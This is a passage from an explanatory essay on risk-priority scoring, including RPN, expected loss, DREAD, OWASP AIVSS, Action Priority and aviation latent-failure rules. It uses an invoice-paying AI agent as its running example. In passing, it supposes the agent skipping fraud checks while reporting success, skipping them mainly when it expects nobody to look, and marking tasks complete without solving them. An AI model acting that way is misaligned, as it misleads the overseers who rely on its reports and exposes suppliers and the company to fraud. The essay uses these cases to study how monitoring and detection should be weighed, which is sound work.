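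False alarms cost money too. If the monitor for wrong amounts raises 99 a month, at a false alarm rate of 1%, and each also takes $20 of staff time, they cost $1,980 a month. This cost comes from the monitor and not from any failure mode, so it should count in the decision to run the monitor. The monitor prevents $12,000 of harm a month, so it is worth running at the 1% rate. At about 6%, false alarms would cost as much as the monitor saved, before counting the price of the software.

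A false alarm that halts operations can do much more harm than wasting staff time. SINTEF's *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010), a handbook from a Norwegian research institute, covers systems that shut down industrial plants in an emergency. An unnecessary shutdown counts as a "safe" failure, but the plant loses production, may burn off gas, and then faces a hazardous restart. An agent that halts all payments at every warning could similarly harm suppliers who need the money.

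### A control that reverses the ranking

Suppose the company starts checking the fraud log and catches half of the skipped checks. The detection probability d rises from 0.05 to 0.5, and the team lowers the detection rating D from 10 to 5. The RPN for skipped checks falls from 180 to 90, below the 125 for wrong amounts, so the team turns to the wrong amounts. But the skipped checks still cost $25,000 a month, about three times as much as the wrong amounts. The skipped checks would remain more expensive until d reached 0.84.

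The severity and occurrence ratings cause more of the error than the detection rating, which fell by half while the expected loss fell by nearly half. An uncaught skipped fraud check does 50 times as much harm as a wrong amount, but their severity ratings are 9 and 5. Severity times occurrence therefore ranks the skipped check lower, with 18 against 25 for the wrong amount, while frequency times harm ranks it higher, with $50,000 against $20,000. The skipped check's original D of 10 had offset this error. A team that measured detection carefully but kept the other ratings would still get the order wrong.

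The loss also shows how much a control is worth. Checking the log would save $22,500 a month, while raising d for the wrong amounts from 0.6 to 0.9 would save $6,000. Brennan's method ranks failures by how much a corrective action would reduce the expected cost, and leaves out actions that cost more than they save. By that standard, the company should check the log first unless that costs at least $16,500 a month more than improving the monitor.

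### Detection as a discount

If nobody ever catches a failure, d is 0 and the expected loss is f × h, the maximum for a given frequency and harm. The skipped fraud checks are already close to their maximum, since making them completely undetectable would raise the expected loss only from $47,500 to $50,000. The dropped payments are far below theirs, and their expected loss would rise from $2,000 to $20,000.

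This means a trivial failure stays trivial even if it is impossible to detect. Suppose the agent misspells a payment reference 100 times a month, nobody notices, and each misspelling does $1 of harm. The misspelling might be rated 1 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 10 for detection. Its RPN would be 70, above the dropped payment's 42, although the misspellings lose $100 a month and the dropped payments lose $2,000.

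The money version of Flaig's replacement for the RPN is C × P / (11 − D), where C is the cost of a failure and P its probability. When D is 10, the divisor is 1, so the score is correctly the full expected cost. When D is 1, the divisor is 10, so even the best detection removes only nine tenths of the cost. A monitor that caught 99.9% of failures would leave a thousandth of the loss, but the formula would still count a tenth, a hundred times too much.

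With the number of cases per month in place of P, the formula gives these results for the invoice agent:

| Failure mode | Monthly loss if d were 0 | D | Flaig's formula | f × (1 − d) × h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped payment | $20,000 | 2 | $2,222 | $2,000 |
| Wrong amount | $20,000 | 5 | $3,333 | $8,000 |
| Skipped fraud check | $50,000 | 10 | $50,000 | $47,500 |

The formula's estimates are close for two of the failures but far too low for the wrong amounts. It converts each D into a detection probability of 1 − 1/(11 − D), so a D of 5 means that the company catches 83% of failures, when it actually catches 60%. A D of 9 means that it catches half, so if the team gave the fraud check a 9 instead of an equally defensible 10, its score would drop to $25,000 even though the facts hadn't changed.

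Flaig presents the formula as a first approximation, and it may be useful to a team that has cost figures but only a rating for detection. But costs can be hard to estimate. One reader of his article doubted that dangers to people could easily be put into dollars, and Flaig replied that some costs are unknowable and that a failure can cost the customer several times what it costs the supplier. For instance, the invoice agent's $200 figure for a dropped payment might leave out what the delay costs the unpaid supplier.

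### Faults that persist

The ceiling assumes that each failure does its harm once. Some faults keep doing harm until someone finds them, and for those

expected loss = onset rate × harm per day × mean days undetected

Suppose a wrong bank account gets into the agent's supplier file, and the agent misdirects five payments a day until the company's next inspection, which always reveals the fault. The company inspects the file every T days. The fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two inspections, so it lasts T/2 days on average. With an inspection every 90 days, the fault lasts an average of 45 days and misdirects 225 payments. With a daily inspection, the averages are half a day and 2.5 payments.

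The detection probability d is zero under either schedule, although one loses 90 times as much as the other.

More frequent inspection also costs more. If the fault begins once a year, each misdirected payment costs $1,000 and each inspection costs $500, then

annual cost = $5,000 × T/2 + $500 × 365/T

Inspecting every 90 days costs about $227,000 a year, nearly all of it in lost payments. Inspecting daily costs $185,000 a year, almost entirely for the inspections themselves. The cheapest interval is about eight and a half days, at roughly $43,000 a year.

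The T/2 result needs adjusting if inspections can miss the fault. If each inspection had an independent 50% chance of revealing the wrong account, the fault would last 1.5 × T on average, which is 135 days and 675 payments for a quarterly inspection. A three-day wait to correct the file after the fault is found would add another 15 payments under either schedule. With perfect inspections, that is a small addition to the 225 payments expected under the quarterly schedule, but six times the 2.5 expected under the daily one.

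Brennan describes an earlier attempt to put detection time into FMEA. In 2003 Rhee and Ishii calculated the labour cost of a failure from the hours staff spend detecting it, fixing it and waiting, multiplied by wages and the number of people. This works for an obvious failure, such as a stopped machine, because people start looking for the cause at once. Nobody looks for a silent failure, so the labour cost of detecting it could be close to zero while the harm continues for weeks.

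### Detected and undetected failures in industrial safety

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems already combine the share of failures caught with the time that the rest go unnoticed. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a storage tank with a separate sensor and valve to prevent overfilling. The valve may not be needed for years, and if it gets stuck during that time, the fault has no effect until the tank starts to overfill and the valve doesn't close.

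The international standard for such systems, IEC 61508, separates dangerous failures, like the stuck valve, from safe ones. It then divides the dangerous failures into those that the equipment's automatic self-tests detect and those that they don't. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share that the self-tests detect. Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage* page gives the relation

λDU = λD × (1 − DC)

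where λD is the rate of all dangerous failures and λDU the rate of undetected ones. This has the same form as f × (1 − d).

Engineers often get these numbers from a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), a method William Goble named in 1994. It adds to an ordinary FMEA a failure rate for each way a component can fail and the probability that the self-tests would reveal that failure. The failure rates come from databases of how components have performed in use. An invoice company has no such database for its agent, so it would have to measure both quantities itself.

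"Undetected" in this field means only that the self-tests miss the failure. Staff look for the remaining failures with a proof test, perhaps once a year, so an undetected failure lasts T/2 on average, like the wrong bank account. A single component would therefore fail to respond about λDU × T/2 of the time.

*Proof-testing strategies induced by dangerous detected failures of safety-instrumented systems* (Liu and Rausand, 2015) analyzes a case in which detected failures are ten times as common as undetected ones. Staff repair a detected failure in eight hours on average, while an undetected one remains for about half a year, until the annual test. In the paper's simulation, detected failures disabled the system for 0.16 hours in every thousand and undetected failures for 8.70, which was 98% of the time without protection.

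The two kinds of downtime also differ in what people can do about them. Liu and Rausand point out that operators who know a safety system is out of action can take precautions. The invoice company could likewise hold large payments if it knew its fraud service was down, but not if the agent keeps reporting successful checks.

Liu and Rausand also tested an easy way to find hidden failures sooner, which was to have the repair crew check for them whenever a self-test revealed a failure. With the original failure rates, this lowered the downtime from undetected failures only slightly, from 8.70 to 8.21 hours per thousand, because the chance of a detected failure in any year was less than one in six. When detected failures were ten times as frequent, the downtime fell to 5.27 hours per thousand.

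The invoice agent offers many more such occasions for inspection. The company catches 12 wrong amounts a month. If it inspected the whole supplier file after each one, a wrong bank account would go undetected for about 2.4 days on average instead of 45. This assumes that catches come at random times and that the extra inspection costs little, as it may for a crew already working on a valve.

### Discovery without a schedule

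Many faults are found because a supplier complains or someone happens to check the accounts. In the simplest model, an existing fault has the same chance of discovery every day, so its time undetected is exponentially distributed. If that chance is 1 in 45, the mean is 45 days, the same as with quarterly inspection, and the agent again misdirects 225 payments on average.

But quarterly inspection never lets the fault last more than 90 days, while under the exponential model of chance discovery about 14% of faults last longer than that. If the harm per day is constant, the average loss is the same in both cases. If the total harm grows with the square of the time undetected, perhaps because a thief becomes bolder, the average loss is 50% higher with chance discovery than with quarterly inspection.

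Kwon, Hong and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Evaluation Based on the Time Dependent Expected Loss Model in FMEA*, use exponential times to model a race between detection and failure. First a cause appears, such as too little protective wax inside a car door. Then either someone detects it or the door rusts. If the two waiting times are independent, the probability that failure comes first is

1 − d = mean time to detection / (mean time to detection + mean time to failure)

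For one cause in their example, the mean times are seven years to detection and eight to failure, so failure comes before detection 7/15 of the time, or 47%. Another cause also takes seven years to detect but 200 to produce rust, so failure comes first only 3% of the time. So d depends on how quickly the cause leads to failure as well as on the monitor. If the invoice company takes five days on average to notice an altered bank account, a third of alterations will do harm when the next payment to that supplier is on average ten days away, and two thirds will when it is on average two and a half days away.

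Kwon and colleagues multiply this probability by an expected loss that depends on how much of the car's ten-year service period remains when the failure occurs. They compare the results with the RPNs for six causes of rust. The largest RPN is 14 times the smallest, but in the version where losses rise fastest, the largest expected loss is over a billion times the smallest. Kwon and colleagues report that both methods rank the causes in the same order, although the two smallest risks change places in their tables. They also chose the rates with the original ratings in mind, so the agreement among the larger risks is weak evidence for the RPN. The sizes are more informative than the order, since a cause with an RPN of 28 might seem to deserve some attention but has a negligible expected loss.

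### What the formula needs

The first requirement is to know how often a failure occurs, which is difficult when failures are rare. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with two undetected failures per million hours would pass about 56 annual tests before failing one. A plant with 25 such components would find a failure about every two years, but a company with a single agent has no such group from which to estimate the frequency.

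If the company infers the frequency from the failures it catches, the estimated loss has no upper limit. Each caught failure represents (1 − d)/d uncaught ones, which is 19 when d is 0.05 and 99 when d is 0.01. The true loss still can't exceed f × h, but a low d can make the estimate of f almost arbitrary, so an unknown frequency needs its own estimation method.

The company also needs to know the detection probability d, and errors in d matter most when detection is good. If a supplier of monitoring software claims a d of 0.99 and the real figure is 0.9, the company will underestimate its loss by a factor of ten. For the skipped fraud check, raising d from 0 to 0.2 only lowers the loss from $50,000 to $40,000, so the company would do better to spend its effort on estimating the frequency.

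Experience with industrial equipment suggests that claimed values are often too optimistic. SINTEF reports that manufacturers often predict failure rates that are a tenth or less of what plants have seen in operation. The possible reasons it lists include overoptimistic diagnostic coverage and the omission of systematic failures, which come from errors in design, software or operation rather than wear. An AI agent's failures are mostly systematic. If the agent misreads one supplier's template every time, its monthly error count depends on how many invoices that supplier sends, so last year's average may be a poor guide.

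Finally, the formula multiplies averages, which is safe only if they don't depend on each other in ways the company has overlooked. Suppose ten of the 20 wrong amounts cost $100 each and ten cost $1,900, for an average of $1,000. If the monitor catches all the large errors and two small ones, the uncaught loss is $800. If it catches all the small errors and two large ones, the loss is $15,200. The frequency is 20 and d is 0.6 in both cases. The right value for h is the average harm of the uncaught failures, but the failures the company can examine are mostly the ones it caught.

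Similarly, a second monitor adds less protection if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Two monitors that each catch 60% of wrong amounts would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, but if both use the same AI model and misread the same invoices, the total could stay at 60%. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a system needs two of its three components to work. Only 10% of the failures affect all three at once, but these account for about 87% of the time without protection.

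Frequency and detection can also affect each other directly. If a new invoice format raised the number of wrong amounts from 20 to 100 a month, the formula would give a loss of $40,000 with d at 0.6. But the extra alarms might overwhelm the reviewers, and if d fell to 0.3, the loss would be $70,000. In deceptive failures, the agent itself can create this dependence, for example by skipping fraud checks mainly when it expects nobody to look.

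## Adding detectability as one factor among many

A company that can't estimate frequencies and detection probabilities can instead give each factor points and add them up. In an additive score, low points on one factor offset high points on another. The simplest version for the invoice agent is S + O + D. The dropped payment scores 3 + 7 + 2 = 12, the wrong amount 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, and the skipped fraud check 9 + 2 + 10 = 21, the same order as with the RPN.

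The sum is less sensitive than the product to the guess about occurrence. If the team rated the fraud check's occurrence 1 instead of 2, its RPN would halve, but its total would drop by only one point and it would still rank first. If the company then caught half of the skipped checks and lowered D to 5, the total would be 16, still just above the total for the wrong amount. This ranking matches the order of the expected losses, which the RPN reversed.

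But a point of D adds the same amount to the score however little harm the failure does. The misspelled payment reference scores 1 + 7 + 10 = 18 and ranks above the wrong amount, although the misspelling costs only $100 a month. The RPN ranked it lower, in third place.

### Discoverability in DREAD

Microsoft's older DREAD method for rating security threats adds up scores for five factors: damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) traces it to the Internet Explorer team and a 2003 book by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc. Microsoft no longer uses it, but some companies and government organisations still do. One version, in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, a guide the company no longer maintains, gives each factor 1 to 3 points and rates a total of 12 to 15 as High, 8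 to 11 as Medium and 5 to 7 as Low.

Discoverability in DREAD is how easily an attacker could find the vulnerability, so an obscure bug gets only 1 point. FMEA's D runs the other way, rising as the flaw gets harder for the owner to find. If nobody could tell that the invoice agent skips fraud checks, its discoverability would be 1 and its D would be 10. The low discoverability isn't very reassuring here, because a fraudster who sends fake invoices to hundreds of companies profits from a skipped check without knowing about it.

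LeBlanc pointed out a problem with adding the scores in a 2007 blog post, which eSecurity Planet's *Which Threat Risk Model Is Right for Your Organization?* (2016) quotes. On the original ten-point scales, a flaw that scores 1 for damage and 10 for everything else, such as pop-up ads, gets the same total as a flaw that scores 1 for discoverability and 10 for everything else, which might destroy the universe. LeBlanc called this "an obvious malfunction". According to eSecurity Planet, this led to the switch to three-point scales. The two flaws would still tie on those scales, at 13, which is rated High.

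Some users fix discoverability at the maximum. OpenStack's *OSSA Metrics*, a draft scoring guide for open-source cloud software, averages the five factors and sets discoverability to 10 by convention, even for privately reported flaws. The software company Cyral writes that the original book also assumed the maximum. The usual reason is that someone will eventually find the flaw.

The security specialist Adam Shostack gives further reasons to distrust discoverability as a factor. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates*, he notes that it can go from 1 on Monday to 10 on Tuesday if someone publishes the flaw, and that people tend to underestimate it for their own products. It is also easy to manipulate. Shostack (2019), in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, describes teams that treat a score of 8 or more as critical. If someone asks whether lowering discoverability from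 7 to 6 would bring the score just under 8, the change is hard to refuse without a definition of the difference between 6 and 7.

OpenStack gives every flaw a discoverability of 10, which adds two points to its average score. This can't change how flaws rank, but it can push a flaw over a threshold. For example, a flaw that let some users read passwords from a configuration file scored 7.4, but would have scored 5.4 with a discoverability of 0.

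The equivalent for the invoice agent would be to set every D to 10, as if nobody would ever notice a failure. The totals would be 20 for the dropped payment, 20 for the wrong amount and 21 for the fraud check. That might be a sensible precaution before anyone has tested the monitors, but afterwards the totals would be no lower for failures that a working monitor detects.

Microsoft eventually replaced DREAD with a "bug bar", which sets out in advance how serious each kind of bug is. Shostack says it did so because DREAD scores repeatedly disagreed with the company's ratings of bugs that outsiders had found. In *dread and the phb*, a 2007 Microsoft blog post, a member of the Office team wrote that DREAD was meant to support a technical discussion, and that managers needed a paragraph of explanation more than a score.

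### Detection as one of eight factors

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a general method for rating software risks in which weaker detection raises the risk score, as it does in FMEA. To estimate likelihood, OWASP averages eight factors, each scored up to 9. One of them, "intrusion detection", is 1 if the application actively detects attacks, 3 if someone reviews the logs, 8 if nobody reviews them, and 9 if there are no logs.

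OWASP's method averages eight factors to get the likelihood, so going from the best detection to none raises it by only one point. In OWASP's worked example, intrusion detection is scored 2 and the likelihood is 4.375, which is Medium. If the application kept no logs, the likelihood would be 5.25, which is still Medium.

Traceability has more influence on impact, the other half of the score. "Loss of accountability", which measures whether an attack could be traced to an individual, is one of four factors averaged to give technical impact, so it can move that average by two points. In the same example, it is 8 and the technical impact is 7.25, or High. With full traceability, the technical impact would fall to 5.5, or Medium. But OWASP recommends using business impact instead whenever information about it is available, and business impact has no factor for traceability.

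### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP's newer method, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), is specifically for AI agents. The project released version 0.8, apparently the latest, on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS starts with a flaw's score under CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for software vulnerabilities, and adds points for features of the agent that could make the flaw worse.

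There are ten such features: autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictable behaviour, opacity, memory, changeable identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. Each scores 0, 0.5 or 1. Opacity is 0 if people can fully trace what the agent did, 0.5 if the logs are partial, and 1 if nobody can tell why it took an action. The formulas in OWASP's document are

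uplift = (10 − base) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.0 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if nobody knows of an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. A final score of 9.0 or more is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High and 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium.

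Full opacity adds at most a tenth of the gap between the base score and 10. With a multiplier of 0.97, that is 0.78 points at a base of 2.0 but only 0.06 at a base of 9.4. Opacity therefore adds least to the scores of the most severe flaws, whereas in the expected-loss formula, missing a failure adds more to the expected loss when the failure does more harm. This mismatch results from the cap at 10 and matters less than it might seem, since a flaw with a base of 9.4 and no mitigation is Critical even without the points for opacity.

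One of OWASP's ten worked examples is about untraceability. A coding error leaves logs missing or wrong across several agents, so nobody can reconstruct an incident. The base score is 5.3 and the factors add up to 6.5, which gives a final score of 8.3. If opacity were 0 instead of 1, the score would be 7.8, which is still High.

All ten examples have an opacity of 1, so opacity doesn't help rank them. The reasons for that rating vary. In one example, nobody can trace why an agent chose a tool. In another, a faked identity deceives the victim, and in a third, the agent cannot determine where its information came from. These would need different remedies, and only the first clearly fits the scale's definition of opacity.

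The factors also have equal weights, so opacity counts as much as control through natural language. A separate table in the document lists opacity as a high-impact factor for four of the ten risks, but the formula doesn't use that table. The project's contributors don't seem to think traceability deserves more weight. In a December 2025 survey, they ranked untraceability among the less severe risks, although OWASP thinks they saw it as something that makes other failures worse.

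A monitor can lower the score more through the mitigation factor than through traceability. In the untraceability example, full traceability would take about half a point off the score of 8.3, while partial mitigation would lower it to 6.9 and strong mitigation to 5.5. With strong mitigation, no flaw can score above 6.7, so even the worst would be rated Medium. A team that claimed strong mitigation on the basis of an untested monitor would therefore understate the score of a severe failure by much more than a team that misjudged opacity. OWASP requires evidence that such controls work under real conditions, and describes the 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigation as provisional.

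### When nobody has reported an attack

The threat multiplier can outweigh opacity. Suppose two companies use the invoice agent, and both have a flaw with a base score of 7.0 that lets an attacker's invoice bypass the fraud check. The first company has full logs and has seen attackers use the flaw, so its multiplier is 1.0. Its factors add up to 7, so its score is 7 + 3 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 9.1 (Critical). The second company's agent differs only in being fully opaque, so its factors add up to 8. Nobody has reported an attack, so the multiplier is 0.5 and the score is 7 + 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8.2 (High).

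The second company gets the lower score even though it can't see what its agent does. Its opacity adds 0.15 points, but its lower multiplier takes away 1.2. The missing logs may be why nobody has reported anything.

OWASP could reply that the multiplier measures exploit maturity (how close attackers are to a working method), not whether a victim would notice. Researchers can demonstrate an exploit on a test system without the victim's logs. The multiplier also defaults to 0.97, because attacks on agents are often written in ordinary language and take little work to reuse. With that default, the traceable agent would score 9.0 and the opaque one 9.3, which is the right order.

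These replies mostly work, but they depend on how the assessor uses the 0.5. That score is reasonable for a flaw that many people have tried and failed to exploit, but much harder to justify for an untested flaw in one company's own agent, where "no known exploit" may only mean that nobody has looked.

OWASP also warns that the steps between AIVSS scores, like those between FMEA ratings, may not be equal. It advises teams to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent but to act on differences between severity bands. This advice doesn't help with the two companies, because their scores fall in different bands. The warning also applies only to the final scores, even though the formula adds ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1 as if the steps between them were equal.

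AIVSS is also hard to apply to ordinary mistakes, because it scores vulnerabilities that someone might exploit, and the invoice agent can misread an amount without any attacker. An assessor who applied the 0.5 multiplier because there was no exploit would halve the uplift for a failure that happens 20 times a month.

### A decision tree instead of a sum

OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method to use alongside the scores. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, has drafted one part, the *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*. The draft combines three judgments about an agent: how much power it has to act, how much it adapts to its surroundings, and whether its behaviour is verifiable, uncertain or opaque. A table uses these judgments to assign the agent to one of three levels, "copilot", "specialist" or "prime mover".

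In seven of the nine combinations of power and adaptation, changing the behaviour from verifiable to opaque raises the agent by one level. One exception is already at the top level. The other, an agent with moderate power in a "connected" environment, is a specialist however opaque its behaviour is.

Opacity has much more influence here than it does as one of ten factors, but its effect depends on the other two judgments. It makes the invoice agent a prime mover instead of a specialist if the company considers the agent connected and highly powerful, but changes nothing if the company thinks the agent has only moderate power. CERT/CC also intends the level to describe the whole system, not each vulnerability, so the level can't distinguish the agent's noticeable failures from its silent ones.

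### When adding is legitimate

Adding points is mathematically sound if they are logarithms of real quantities, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The expected uncaught loss then becomes

log(loss) = log f + log(1 − d) + log h

With logarithms to base 10, each extra point means ten times the loss:

| Failure mode | log f | log(1 − d) | log h | Sum | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
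| Dropped payment | 2.00 | −1.00 | 2.30 | 3.30 | $2,000 |
| Wrong amount | 1.30 | −0.40 | 3.00 | 3.90 | $8,000 |
| Skipped fraud check | 0.00 | −0.02 | 4.70 | 4.68 | $47,500 |

The detection term either lowers a failure's score or leaves it unchanged. It is 0 for a failure that nobody can catch, −1 when a monitor catches 90% of cases, and −2 when a monitor catches 99%. The misspelled reference would score 2 and rank last.

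The invoice agent's severity and occurrence ratings happen to behave much like logarithms. Each extra point of severity means about 2.2 to 2.7 times as much harm, and each extra point of occurrence means about 2.2 to 2.7 times as many cases. The sums S + O are 10, 10 and 11, and the corresponding values of frequency times harm are $20,000, $20,000 and $50,000. The sums therefore give the right order, which S × O did not, and the one-point difference corresponds to a factor of 2.5.

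The detection ratings don't fit this pattern. Between the dropped payment and the wrong amount, D rises from 2 to 5 while the share of uncaught cases rises from 10% to 40%, a factor of about 1.6 per point. Between the wrong amount and the fraud check, the factor is only about 1.2 per point. S + O + D therefore gives detection too much weight. The fraud check scores six points higher than the wrong amount, which at a factor of 2.5 per point would mean a loss 244 times as large. The actual loss is about six times as large.

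The company could correct this by dropping D and subtracting points for the share of failures it catches. If each point represents a factor of 2.5, catching 60% of failures subtracts one point and catching 90% subtracts about two and a half. The scores would then be 7.5 for the dropped payment, 9.0 for the wrong amount and 10.9 for the fraud check, and the gaps between them would match the ratios between the expected losses. But this requires an estimate of d, and with one, the company could calculate the loss directly. The points are mainly useful for people who find a short scale easier to work with than dollars.

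In AIVSS, opacity adds about 13 times as many points to a base score of 2.0 as to one of 9.4. If the points were logarithms and opacity multiplied risk by a fixed factor, it would add the same number to every base score.

### Detectability inside the severity rating

A combined rating can also hide detectability. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, lists 12 examples of agent failures and labels each one Critical or High. The label combines four criteria: how widely the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, how autonomous the agent was, and whether anyone could detect the failure before it did harm. The review describes the labels as illustrative and doesn't rate the criteria separately.

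When detectability is one factor among many, failures that need different responses can get the same rating. In the examples, an agent stuck in a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service is rated High, and so is an agent that marks a task complete without solving it. The loop would probably show up quickly in a bill or a usage limit, while the false completion could go unnoticed for months. A spending cap would help with the loop, but catching the false completion requires someone to check the work.

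A combined label is also hard to update. Suppose the invoice company rated the skipped fraud check Critical, partly because nobody would notice that the check had been skipped. The company then started catching half of the cases, but each uncaught case would still cause $50,000 of harm. Without a record of how much detectability had contributed to the label, the company couldn't tell whether to lower it. If the company also used the label as the severity rating in an FMEA, it would count poor detection twice, in S and in D.

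A fault that persists can do more harm the longer it goes undetected. The company can include that time in its estimate of the harm and still record separately how likely anyone is to catch the failure. Syed and colleagues also mix severity and detectability in their tiers for deployed agents. They define the top three tiers by how serious or reversible the harm is, and the lowest as "easily verified", so an agent whose mistakes are trivial but almost impossible to check doesn't clearly belong in any tier.

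## Separate limits for hidden failures

When a risk score multiplies or adds its factors, a good rating on one can offset a bad rating on another. Two industries limit this offsetting. Car manufacturers look up each combination of ratings in a table that gives detection less influence than severity. Aviation regulators set limits on hidden failures that apply even when the overall probability of an accident is low enough.

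### The Action Priority table

Action Priority (AP) replaced the RPN in the car industry's 2019 handbook. Teams still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but instead of multiplying the ratings, they look up the combination in a table that gives a priority of High, Medium or Low. Severity affects the priority most, followed by occurrence and then detection. According to AIAG, carmakers that now accept the handbook include General Motors, Ford, Stellantis, BMW and Volkswagen.

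Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, condenses the table, which runs over several pages, into a small grid. These are its entries for two ranges of severity:

| Severity | Occurrence | D = 1 | D = 2–4 | D = 5–6 | D = 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 9–10 | 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
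| 9–10 | 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 9–10 | 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 4–6 | 8–10 | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 4–6 | 6–7 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4–6 | 4–5 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| 4–6 | 1–3 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

If the result is High, the team must improve its controls or document a strong reason why the current ones are good enough. If the result is Medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is Low, neither is required.

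William Levinson, writing in Quality Digest, uses two failures that both have an RPN of 240 to illustrate the problem the table fixes. One has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 8 and a D of 3. The manufacturer catches almost every case before shipment, but one that escapes can kill a customer. The other has a severity of 3, an occurrence of 8 and a D of 10, so nearly every case reaches a customer but causes only mild annoyance. The AP is High for the deadly failure and Medium for the annoying one.

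Wheeler's three-digit code is a strict ordering that ranks 811 above 799, but the AP table rates 811 Low and 799 High. This flexibility also makes the table more lenient than the older practice of acting on every failure with a severity of 9 or 10. For example, the table rates a failure that could kill someone as Low if its occurrence score is 3 and its detection score is 4.

### The invoice agent in the table

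The skipped fraud check, with ratings of 9, 2 and 10, has an AP of High. The wrong amount (5, 5, 5), the dropped payment (3, 7, 2) and the misspelled payment reference (1, 7, 10) are all Low. The table therefore picks out the most expensive failure, but it gives the other three the same priority, though they cost $8,000, $2,000 and $100 a month. It also doesn't require the company to do anything about those three.

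AP also works better than the RPN did with the new control. When the company starts catching half of the skipped checks and lowers D to 5, their AP falls to Medium, which is still above the AP for the wrong amount. But if a better control caught 70% of them and the team lowered D to 4, their AP would be Low, even though the skipped checks would still cost $15,000 a month, nearly twice as much as the wrong amounts.

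The result depends heavily on the guessed occurrence rating. If the team rated the skipped check's occurrence 1 instead of 2, the AP would drop from High straight to Low, even with a D of 10. Levinson defends this because the handbook reserves an occurrence of 1 for failures that cannot physically happen. Controls that rely on people's behaviour can't get a rating below 2.

An instruction telling the agent never to skip a fraud check is closer to a behavioural control than to a physical one. Payment software that blocks the release of money until the fraud service returns a result would better justify a score of 1. An empty incident log would not justify that score, but a team that gave a 1 because its log was empty would remove the failure from its list.

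### Criticisms of Action Priority

Sometimes the table gives too little credit for good detection. Levinson gives an example from the engineer Shigeo Shingo in which a worker has to seat a metal part against three reference surfaces before a machine drills it. With ratings of 7 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection, the AP is High. The factory then wired the surfaces so that the drill wouldn't start unless the part touched all three. This cost about $25 and the errors disappeared, but lowering the detection rating to 2 still leaves the AP at High.

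Levinson sees some benefit in this, since workers still had to reposition misaligned parts, and a Low rating might have led managers to forget the problem. The drawback may be more serious for an AI agent, because a company can often block a bad payment more easily than it can stop the agent from attempting one. If the severity is 7 or more and the failure is very common, even blocking nearly every bad payment would not lower the AP.

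The table can also understate hidden failures of moderate severity. It gives a Medium to a failure rated 6 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 10 for detection, which means the failure is fairly harmful, happens often and can't be detected. Its RPN is 420, which Barsalou gives as the highest possible for a Medium. A failure rated 5, 2 and 10 gets a Low, while one rated 10, 5 and 2 gets a High, although both have an RPN of 100.

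Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings to test whether AP would reduce the work. A team that acted on every RPN of at least 100 would have to address 5,141 combinations, and a team that acted only on High AP would have to address 3,199. Acting on both High and Medium wouldn't reduce the work. The simulation made every rating from 1 to 10 equally common, so the saving in a real analysis could be quite different.

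In a comment under Levinson's article, Harpster criticises the handbook's method more than its table. He thinks the handbook confuses FMEA with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to its causes, and so lets teams list causes that aren't root causes. If he is right, teams may be giving accurate priorities to the wrong causes.

### The aviation rule on latent failures

AP still combines everything into one grade, so good enough detection can lower some grades from High to Low. A US rule for airliners and other large aircraft, in force since September 2024, treats hidden failures separately. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) sets out the rule and the agency's reasons for it.

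The main limit on accidents is an average probability. A catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as roughly 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how manufacturers can comply, traces the figure to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British regulator started from about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. It later divided the resulting 10⁻⁷ per flight hour equally among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions.

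An aircraft with a latent failure in a backup may be one more failure away from a crash. The earlier rules allowed such designs as long as the average probability was low enough. The new rule requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical and, where they can't, to minimise how long the failures stay hidden. A latent failure is significant if it could combine with other failures or events to produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition.

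The guidance prefers automatic monitoring, followed by quick checks such as a self-test at power-up. Maintenance at long intervals is a last resort.

Stricter conditions apply when two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden, or "latent", for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding more fault tolerance, such as another backup, is impractical. It must also show that once one latent failure exists, the probability of catastrophe is "remote", which means at most about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Finally, for each active failure (one that shows itself when it happens), the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it must add up to no more than 1/1000.

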